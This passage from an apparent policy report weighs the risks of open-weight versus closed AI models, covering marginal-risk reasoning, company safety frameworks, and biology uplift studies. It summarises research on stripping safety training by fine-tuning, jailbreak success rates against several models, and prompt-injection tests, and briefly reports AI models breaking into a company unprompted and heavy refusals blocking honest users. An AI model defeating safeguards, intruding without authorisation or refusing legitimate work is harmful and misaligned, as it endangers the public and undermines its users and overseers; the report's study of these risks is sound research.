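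Wei and colleagues also interviewed AI policy experts in early 2024, none of whom worked for a company developing general-purpose models. In most of the 17 interviews, the experts worried that industry influence would make rules too weak or prevent them altogether. This is the opposite of what Ng and Sacks fear, and companies that want fewer rules can use their influence in this way.

The accusers and their allies have interests too. LeCun worked for Meta, which makes its money from advertising and can afford to give models away. Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) reported that Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI. Sacks replied that he had sold holdings worth hundreds of millions of dollars, that the job had cost him money, and that the government's ethics office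 had approved his waivers. Artzi suggests that Nvidia gains when many companies train and run models and none is large enough to design its own chips. Hugging Face's business is sharing models, and cloud companies rent out the machines that run them. Academics like Artzi need open models for their research.

These interests are mixed. Defense One (2026) noted that companies behind the July letter had invested billions in closed developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Some people who suspect Anthropic's motives also have no competing product. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* on the technology blog Techdirt, accused the company of opposing a ban while wanting to prohibit everything that makes open models good. Judging the claims by self-interest alone would mean dismissing nearly everyone on both sides, and it would not show how dangerous open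 models are.

### What the 2024 argument took for granted

Eiras and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were too limited to cause catastrophes, so they wrote that safety in the near and mid-term mainly meant stopping models from producing toxic content, giving dangerous advice or following malicious instructions. That was a reasonable judgement about many models in early 2024, but it is hard to defend for hacking in 2026. In July, OpenAI's models broke into a real company without anyone instructing them to. In August, OpenAI said that its unreleased Astra model posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under its own safety framework. These models were closed, but open models reach similar capabilities after a lag.

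Without this premise, the four rebuttals lose different amounts of force. Even an imperfect safeguard might be very valuable if the model could help someone start an epidemic, whereas a closed model's better record of refusing insults matters little because insults do limited harm. A rare leak is also much better than certain publication when a single copy can be disastrous. The claim that criminals can build their own models becomes less convincing as the best models get further beyond what criminals could train. The rebuttal about other defences loses the least force, because a stronger model still can't supply a laboratory. But its strength depends on the crime, and someone has to measure how much the remaining obstacles hold people back.

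The arguments that openness protects people don't depend on models being weak. The danger of a few companies controlling AI grows as AI becomes more powerful, and so does the value of giving defenders good tools. Supporters of openness can therefore argue that publishing a dangerous model would prevent more harm than it caused. That claim requires much more evidence than the original argument, which could dismiss the worst harms without weighing them against the benefits.

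Eiras and colleagues also give developers little help in deciding whether to release a model's weights. Their five recommendations include testing new models before release, but they don't say how dangerous a model must be before a developer should keep its weights private. They could leave this out in 2024 because they didn't expect near or mid-term models to be that dangerous. A developer whose tests now show that a model gives serious help with hacking or biological weapons would need a threshold or some other way to decide.

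## The middle position: judge each release by the risk it adds

One way to judge a release is to ask how much it would add to the harm people can already do. Kapoor and colleagues turned this idea of marginal risk into a six-step procedure in 2024. The procedure can give different results for two models, or for two uses of the same model, so it doesn't settle whether open models are safe in general.

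### How the procedure works

An analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time, such as scam emails tailored to each victim. The analyst first describes the threat, including who the scammers are and what resources they have. The analyst then establishes how much harm these scams do without open models, and which defences already exist, such as spam filters.

The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the existing risk. A model that repeats biology from Wikipedia adds little risk, and a spam filter may catch a scam email whether a person or a model wrote it. The fifth step is to ask how easily people could build new defences, perhaps using AI. Finally, the analyst writes down the assumptions and uncertainties, such as how fast models will improve.

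The analyst can also compare an open release with a closed release of the same model, but has to include the failures of the closed model's safeguards.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the procedure to two kinds of misuse and got opposite results. One was automated searching for security flaws in software, where they judged the marginal risk low. Hackers had used automated tools to find flaws for years, and defenders could use them too, with better access to their own systems. The researchers also showed ChatGPT and the open model Llama 2 a piece of code with a recently reported flaw, and both models found the flaw.

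Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People could already make such images with Photoshop, but once someone fine-tunes an open image model to depict a specific person, others can make them without any expertise. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop. Nobody can recall the models already released, so Kapoor and colleagues favour acting against the tailored versions and the spread of the images. Withholding the next model may therefore not help much, even when the marginal risk is high.

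The verdict on security flaws depended on the assumption that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Anyone who relies on that verdict in 2026 has to recheck the assumption, especially after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

Kapoor and colleagues also scored seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse. Only one, on computer-generated images of child sexual abuse, fully covered all six steps. Four gave no evidence of marginal risk. A study of biological weapons, for example, didn't compare open models with information already on the internet. A study of disinformation showed that models made propaganda cheaper to write, but left out the cost of spreading it, which is probably larger. Kapoor and colleagues scored Seger and colleagues' paper only on hacking. It didn't identify clear attackers or compare open models with jailbroken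 closed ones.

These gaps left the case against open models mostly unproven in early 2024. They don't show that the risk was small or, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, that the studies were wrong. The procedure also isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it provides no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of openness and covers only known risks.

The US government soon applied similar reasoning. A 2023 executive order had required the Commerce Department to report on the benefits and risks of open models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024. The agency assessed marginal risk and found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at that time. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and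 prepare to act if the evidence changed.

That was a reasonable response to weak evidence, but monitoring helps only if the government knows when to act. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, government bodies including the NTIA have recognised restricting publication as one of the strongest safeguards, but there is still no clear way to decide when to use it.

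### How small increases add up

An example with invented numbers shows the main weakness of judging releases one at a time. Suppose criminals attempt a certain fraud 200 times a year. Without AI, 1% of attempts would succeed. Existing models raise that to 3%, and a new open model would raise it to 3.5%.

The new model adds 0.5 percentage points to the risk from existing models, or one more successful fraud a year. Compared with a world without AI, it adds 2.5 points, or five more frauds a year. Both figures are correct, but they use different baselines.

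Suppose developers may publish any model that adds less than one point to the existing risk. If ten developers in turn release models that each add half a point, every release is allowed, but the total risk rises by five points.

| Invented example | Success rate | Frauds a year | Added by the latest release | Added since before AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1% | 2 | – | – |
| Existing models | 3% | 6 | – | 2 points |
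| After the 1st release | 3.5% | 7 | 0.5 points | 2.5 points |
| After the 4th release | 5% | 10 | 0.5 points | 4 points |
| After the 5th release | 5.5% | 11 | 0.5 points | 4.5 points |
| After the 10th release | 8% | 16 | 0.5 points | 7 points |

Each of the ten releases passes, yet together they raise the number of frauds from 6 to 16. Bengio and colleagues raise this objection in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The marginal risks are calculated correctly, since the ten increases add up to the total increase. The mistake is to give each developer a new allowance for added risk without tracking the total.

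The result is worse if the rule limits each increase to a percentage of the existing risk. If each release could raise the success rate by a sixth of its current level, which is half a point at 3%, ten releases could take it from 3% to about 14%. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this kind of exponential growth and argues that developers should never justify an open release just by comparing it with their previous one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because the same percentage rise means many more deaths from a common cause such as heart attacks than from a rare one such as shark attacks.

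Real estimates are much harder to make. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes first estimating the risk without language models, using historical frequencies, past cases and expert review, and then estimating how much the models add. This works best for crimes with a long record. For the risk that an AI system will escape human control, there is no earlier period to use as a baseline.

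### Using competitors as the baseline

Companies can also use the choice of baseline to excuse their releases. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that developers compare their models with different baselines: human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model. A company that uses a competitor's model can argue that its own release adds almost no risk, and the competitor can then make the same argument by comparing its next model with that release.

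Several companies have included a version of this argument in their safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle dangerous models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with such frameworks referred to it, directly or indirectly: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

Anthropic's first framework, from 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. Anthropic broadened this exception in October 2024. Under the May 2025 version, it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, since Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be "small". Anthropic would also have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government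 to regulate.

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It would also have to stay more protective than the competitor. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of the company's approach.

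In September 2025 Google DeepMind dropped a line that had made adopting some protections conditional on others doing the same. But it kept the option of using weaker security for a model if public models with weaker security are at least as capable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked the company down for letting comparisons with competitors justify deployment. Microsoft's framework includes "currently available open-weights models" in its baseline. An open release may therefore give closed developers a reason to relax their own safeguards.

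The companies' reasoning is sometimes right. If criminals already have a model that helps them with a crime, restricting an equally useful one may achieve little. But Williams and colleagues point out that this holds only if the criminals know about the other model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. Switching may be hard if the other model is open and needs expensive hardware. A company would also have to judge its competitor's model and safeguards, often from incomplete public information.

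The argument is weaker still for harms that don't depend on a criminal choosing between models. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second with the same independent chance brings the total to almost 2%. A forum post, *Marginal risk is BS*, compares AI developers to a virus laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The carelessness of other laboratories wouldn't excuse this one, because each adds its own chance of an accident. This is a good objection to using competitors as an excuse, but it doesn't refute judging releases by marginal risk, since a correct calculation would count nearly the whole 1% against each laboratory.

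Williams and colleagues also fear a race to the bottom, in which the least careful company sets the standard for everyone. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the competitor would limit how far OpenAI lowered its own safeguards, but it wouldn't stop the competitor from lowering its safeguards further.

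### A fixed baseline or a cap

One reply is to measure every release from the same baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. In the fraud example, the tenth developer would measure an increase of seven points from a fixed baseline, instead of half a point.

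A government could also cap the total risk. If it set the limit at a 5% success rate, the first four releases would pass and the fifth would fail. Better defences could allow more releases. If banks found a way to stop half of the frauds that would otherwise succeed, the fifth release would bring the rate to only 2.75%.

A cap on total risk is fairer to the public than to developers. The first four companies would use up the allowance, and since their models can't be recalled, only better defences could restore it. A fifth company would then have to withhold its model even if it added no more risk than each of theirs had, while a foreign developer might ignore the cap. It therefore makes sense to measure both the increase over existing models, which shows what withholding one release would achieve, and the total, which shows whether the danger is great enough to need stronger defences or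 common rules. But no company can keep the total down alone, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that every company scored below 25% on defining tolerable risk in terms outsiders could verify.

### Tiered release

Several proposals apply the same reasoning in tiers, with more caution for more dangerous models. Many company frameworks already work roughly this way. A company may offer a model only to verified users if it passes a lower danger threshold, and may withhold it from the public if it passes a higher one, as Anthropic did with Mythos because of its hacking abilities. Bengio and colleagues describe staged release, in which a developer gives a model to larger and larger groups while looking for problems.

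The most detailed 2026 proposal for open models is *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the social enterprise Concordia AI and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2. It covers only open models whose risky capabilities approach or match those of frontier models. It sets "yellow lines", which are early warnings that trigger stronger precautions, and "red lines", which mark unacceptable outcomes. Developers would also consider where people will use the model, who might misuse it and how well society could withstand the harm. They would take precautions at a lower level of capability for open models than for closed ones, because they can't rely on filters or restricted access after releasing the weights. Z.ai publishes its own weights, so it benefits from the exemption for weaker models, but the lower thresholds would also apply to it.

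The proposal's scope shifts with the frontier, so a model that needs close scrutiny today could fall outside the rules a year later without becoming any less dangerous. Exempting it would be reasonable if defenders had used the stronger closed models to prepare in the meantime. Otherwise, developers could avoid the rules just by waiting. Fixed limits such as the red lines avoid this problem if they apply to every model that might cross them.

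Any system of tiers also depends on which attackers developers have in mind when they test. A model might add little to the abilities of a government laboratory but a lot to those of an untrained group. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* therefore proposes that developers describe the attacker before testing, including technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. This would make results easier to compare, but it wouldn't remove the uncertainty. The same paper quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". If he is right, these tests can sometimes justify putting a model in a strict tier but can't confirm that it belongs in a lenient one.

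## Whether safeguards survive, in open and in closed models

How much risk a release adds depends partly on whether people can defeat its safeguards. Researchers have tested this since 2023, first by fine-tuning models and later by leaving dangerous material out of their training or attacking them with jailbreaks.

### What fine-tuning does to safety training

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested a small open model from Meta's Llama 2 family and a closed one, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune through its API. They gave the models 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibited, and had GPT-4 score each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5.

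Both models lost most of their safety training after fine-tuning on 100 or fewer harmful examples, although developers use thousands or even millions of examples to instil it. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuning on ten examples cost less than $0.20 and made the model follow nearly any harmful instruction. Ten examples without any openly toxic content had much the same effect, so a provider can't rely on screening customers' data for toxic text. Ordinary, harmless training data also weakened both models' safety, but to a lesser degree.

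Safety training was therefore fragile in the closed model too, once customers could fine-tune it. But OpenAI, unlike Meta, still controlled the altered copies and could shut them down. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing them. Their scores measured whether a model complied with a request, not whether its answer would have helped a criminal.

One explanation for this fragility is that fine-tuning rarely removes what a model knows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. If that is right, an attacker only has to remove the wrapper to recover those abilities.

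Researchers then tried to train models whose safeguards would survive later fine-tuning. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented its method, TAR, as the first to withstand the rigorous attacks considered in the paper. O'Brien and colleagues cite two groups who later found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. They also report that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, consistently undid existing defences. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples.

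*TamperBench* (2026) also found that researchers had tested their defences using different attacks, measures of success and assumptions about the attacker, which made it hard to tell which defences were best. It proposed a common set of tests and ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models. Until developers use tests like these, calling a safeguard "tamper-resistant" means little without stating how much retraining it survived. The developer of an open model also learns more by testing a copy trained to cause harm, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, than by counting how often the original refuses.

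### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues, mainly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tried to prevent a model from learning dangerous material by filtering out biology text that could help with weapons as well as medicine. A program flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list, and a small language model they had trained to separate worrying topics from ordinary biology then checked the flagged documents. The strictest version skipped this second check and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main training set. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

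They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, filtering the data for some models and not for others. They tested the models with questions about facts that are harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons. On the original test, choosing the longest of the four answers was right 46% of the time, so the researchers removed questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. On a harder version, in which the model couldn't compare the possible answers, the filtered models did about as well as chance. Filtering didn't lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

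The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models still substantially resisted relearning it. This was more than ten times as much retraining as safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on harmless text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a leading defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material.

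The attack's ten thousand steps used 300 million tokens, only about 0.05% of what the researchers used to train each model. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per chip. Retraining a much larger model would cost more, but a well-funded group could also afford much more than $100. The result is a large improvement on earlier defences, but it doesn't show that filtering would stop a government or a rich criminal organisation.

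Filtering also failed when the researchers supplied the missing information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the summaries, but no defence withstood the combination of fine-tuning and supplied information.

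O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model can find a dangerous passage with a search tool, so can a person, so the model may add little. This argument is good when the person only needs a fact, but weaker when they need help understanding 20 papers or working out why an experiment failed, and stronger models are better at both. A strong model might also work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology it has learned.

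The researchers hoped to improve on filtering by teaching models false information about biological threats. They found no convincing benefit, and this training often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous topics. They suspect that the false documents still familiarised the models with biology and so helped them guess answers.

### Removable modules

A filtered model is also less useful to a vaccine researcher, who needs much of the same virology as someone building a weapon. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) try to solve this with a single model whose sensitive knowledge is stored in removable parts. Anthropic mentioned this research, which it conducted with AE Studio, in its July statement on open weights.

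The GRAM method adds small modules to an ordinary network, one for each sensitive subject. Training on virology always adjusts the virology module but only sometimes the shared part of the network. Deleting the module then removes much of what the model learned about virology. A developer could publish the weights without that module and offer the complete model to vetted laboratories.

Roland and colleagues measure the result with a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 means the model predicts text on a subject only as well as an ordinary model given 60% of the training. In a test on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.99 on a topic whose module they kept and 0.61 on one whose module they switched off. Models trained separately on filtered stories scored 0.99 on a topic that was kept and 0.65 on one that was filtered out. Perfect removal would score 0, but a model trained on thousands of other stories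 can still predict much of an unfamiliar one.

The researchers also trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. GRAM again came close to matching filtering, and it produced five combinations of abilities from one training run, while filtering needed five runs. It did much better than filtering when only some of the sensitive text had been labelled, a realistic problem with web text. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, the removal worked better as the models grew. However, Kimi K3 is 560 times larger than that, so assuming that GRAM would work as well on the strongest open models would still be a big extrapolation.

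Their retraining tests were also much easier to withstand than those in *Deep Ignorance*, because they fine-tuned each model on only about half a million tokens, some 600 times less text. They describe this as a limited attacker and expect that someone with much more data or computing power could partly restore even knowledge the developer had filtered out. GRAM may eventually make open releases safer, but these experiments don't show that it would stop a determined attacker.

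### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried something similar on a far larger model that it planned to release. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. Moonshot then used its own test of exploiting real software flaws to compare the model with a version trained with that material.

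| Model | Tasks solved on Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But without them, K3.1 Pro would have scored 57.2 points higher than K3, and the cuts removed only 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. The downloadable model is still far better at exploiting flaws than its predecessor.

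Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot noticed the model's hacking ability rising during training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. The company traced the rise to security material in its general training data and to security tasks used in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training favours successful attempts. It removed the security material and the security tasks but kept the general coding tasks.

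The small drop suggests that hacking skills are harder to keep out of a model than knowledge of dangerous biology. A model can be good at programming without knowing how a particular virus spreads, but finding a flaw in a program takes many of the same skills as fixing it. A developer who removed enough coding material to prevent hacking might end up with a model that few programmers would want.

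Moonshot also made its cuts late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so anything K3 learned about security in pre-training could remain in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered their data from the start. Moonshot's result is therefore weak evidence about what earlier and stricter filtering of hacking material could achieve. The result also applies only to the model as released, and someone who fine-tuned it on security material might recover some of the lost points.

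Moonshot made the cuts because it didn't want an open model to push the limits of hacking ability. According to Maier, Moonshot says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, and that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code. A weakness of comparing a model with its competitors is that small increases can add up. K3.1 Pro scored slightly lower than DeepSeek's open model on the test, but would have beaten it without the cuts. The release therefore adds little for a criminal who can already run DeepSeek's model, but a lot compared with what Moonshot had published about three months earlier.

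Even so, Moonshot did something useful by publishing both scores. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their training data, but none had said precisely what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

### Casual users

Most people who ask a model for something harmful won't fine-tune it or search for a jailbreak. They will make ordinary requests, and open models differ a great deal in how they respond to these.

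The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, the Chinese open model that Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests. It usually kept refusing when testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

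But GLM-5.2 refused none of ten longer tasks that required it to develop a working attack on a software flaw, with no criminal purpose stated. NIST, the agency that includes CAISI, reports that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent attempts to develop such attacks either. In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones.

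CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai might use on its hosted service, but tested the American models with their providers' filters switched on. This treats the developers unequally, but the comparison is fair for users because anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 gets it without Z.ai's filters. CAISI also notes that its results are a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, since it tried only prompts and people can also remove an open model's refusals.

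GLM-5.2 did better on a safeguard that protects its own users. When an AI agent reads email or documents, an attacker can hide instructions in them to hijack the agent. None of the 31 public attacks that CAISI tried hijacked GLM-5.2, although the American models withstood more rounds of tailored attacks than it did.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks set by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, and none of its biology tasks with possible harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. GLM-5.2 did worse here than in CAISI's tests, perhaps because the tasks were worded differently. It seems to refuse only openly malicious requests, so a hacker who describes the job as routine security work might get help without any jailbreak.

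Refusing more often is safer only if most of the refusals go to people who would misuse the model. Claude seemed to do well at stopping attackers in SaferAI's test, but Hugging Face's investigators had to give up on closed models because of the same kind of caution. A refusal rate doesn't measure how many honest users a safeguard turns away.

### Determined attackers

How a model responds to casual users is a poor guide to how well it withstands a determined attacker. In tests for the nonprofit FAR.AI, described in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), Moonshot's model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. With a jailbreak, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. The jailbreak didn't require changing the weights, so even an attacker who can't fine-tune a model could get past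 these safeguards.

The safeguards on some closed models also fail. In July 2026, FAR.AI measured the cost of reliably jailbreaking four closed models into helping with the same three kinds of attack. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the jailbreak attempts, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for less than $300. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Grok and Gemini, meaning jailbreaks that work across many requests.

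The failures of Grok and Gemini support Eiras and colleagues' first rebuttal, but the other two results show that some closed developers can now build safeguards that resist skilled testers. If an attacker can break one closed model for $300, stronger safeguards on another protect the public only when the broken model is less useful for the attack.

Jailbreaks still occasionally work on newer models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that in November 2026 tests, a single jailbreak attempt had a 2.9% chance of getting help with biological weapons from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 6.2% chance from Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For chemical weapons, the chances were 1.4% and 5.7%. In a public contest that month, the success rate across 24 models ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

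A low rate per attempt can still become a high chance of success for someone who keeps trying. If *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds and every attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra, biology | Gemini 4 Neon, biology |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 6.2% |
| 10 | 25% | 47% |
| 50 | 77% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | over 99% |

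Only the first row comes from Gray Swan. The rest are a simplified calculation that treats attempts as independent, which real attempts aren't. Attackers learn from their failures, while a filter that stops one attempt may stop every similar one. Each success also produces only one harmful answer, and a weapons project would need many.

Still, the calculation shows why monitoring matters. If OpenAI banned an attacker after ten attempts, the chance of success would stop at 25% unless the attacker opened another account. Someone running an open model at home can make 100 or 10,000 attempts without anyone noticing. Two models that refuse harmful requests equally well can therefore offer very different protection, depending on who controls the computers they run on.

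### Repair

The provider of a closed model can repair it but may choose not to. FAR.AI published its July results with a minimum standard for safeguards, consisting only of defences that other leading developers already used. Google and xAI could therefore meet the standard without inventing anything, but they would have to decide that the protection was worth its cost and the extra refusals. Until they did, a determined attacker would benefit from their inaction.

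Companies that host open models, including Z.ai and Moonshot, can add outside filters, but these work only where someone installs them. One such filter is Mistral's Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. The Next Web reports that Mistral says Shieldstral matches models seven times its size.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model suits open weights better because it doesn't depend on anyone's cooperation after release. Closed developers can do this too, and can also add filters and monitoring, so this approach reduces the safety gap between open and closed models but doesn't eliminate it.

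## Biological weapons: what a downloadable model adds

The risk of biological attack is the main argument for withholding weights, because one successful attack could start a pandemic and, as Anthropic's chief executive argued, a defence could take years to develop.

An attacker would need written knowledge, practical laboratory skill and materials. A model can supply much of the written knowledge by finding and explaining research and turning it into a plan. It can supply only part of the skill. It can suggest why an experiment failed, but keeping cells alive and samples clean takes practice. It can't supply cells, chemicals or equipment, though it may help someone work out what they need.

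Most uplift studies compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet. Few also compare the model with models people can already use, which is necessary to estimate how much risk a release adds.

### RAND's planning exercise

In an early experiment, described in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked 36 people, including experts, students and novices, to play attackers and plan biological attacks. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models. Judges then scored each plan's feasibility on a nine-point scale.

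Plans made with AI scored 0.22 points lower on average, according to AI CERTs, a company that certifies people in AI skills. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if AI made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance in about 64% of such experiments. RAND, the think tank that published the study, concluded that the models of the time didn't measurably change the risk of an attack.

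That was useful evidence in early 2024, but an exercise this small could easily miss a modest effect. The models also refused some requests, and the team that scored highest specialised in jailbreaking. Someone with an open model could train the refusals away instead of jailbreaking it.

### Questions that experts find hard

A year later, models were beating specialists on written tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), people with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% on open-ended biology questions, and by 2025 the best models scored about 60% more than that.

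Open models have now outscored the experts too. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's open model, Beam, with 12 others on tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. On three of the tests, each question lists several statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks all the correct ones and no others. The research problems require written answers.

| Test | Human experts | Beam | Kimi K3 | Best of the 13 |
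|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% | Kimi K3, 59.3% |
| Advanced research problems | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% | Kimi K3, 47.9% |
| Virology methods | 21.1% | 52% | 50.5% | GLM-5.2, 56.4% |
| Laboratory work with dangerous pathogens | 31% | 61% | 60% | Beam, 61% |

The human scores are rough reference points, partly because on some tests experts answered only questions in their field. Even so, all 13 models outscored the experts on molecular biology and on pathogens.

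Companies could once cite poor scores as evidence that a model wasn't dangerous. Newer models score well, but a high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. Specialists write the questions in technical language, and a novice might not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The virology test also leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and none of the four tests involves laboratory work.

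Reflection AI also gave the models 398 dangerous biology requests. Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of them, Beam 64.6% and gpt-oss 61.3%, while none of the other ten refused more than 35.9%. So most of these models score at expert level but refuse only a minority of dangerous requests, even before anyone alters them.

### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices could use this knowledge. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered written questions, sometimes with AI models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer computer tasks, most of them on a single task. The longest allowed up to 13 hours.

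Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They outscored experts on three of the four tests with an expert comparison, although the experts worked without AI and had at most 30 minutes per question. This is strong evidence that models help novices with written and computer work, even though the groups were small and the participants knew whether they had AI.

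The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so people may get more out of the same models as they learn when to trust them. Almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. The study's main models were closed. If closed models were already helping novices this much in 2025, an equally capable open model would have added less than the 4.16 figure suggests.

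UK AISI got a similar result when it asked non-experts to write laboratory instructions for a virus experiment. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing feasible instructions compared with the internet group, with an interval from 2.8 to 7.9. Because odds differ from probabilities, a 10% success rate in the internet group would correspond to about 34% in the AI group, not 47%.

### Novices in a laboratory

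The closest test of practical skill gave a much less dramatic result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the research group Active Site ran in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77 people). The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

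Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus and got no technical instruction. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

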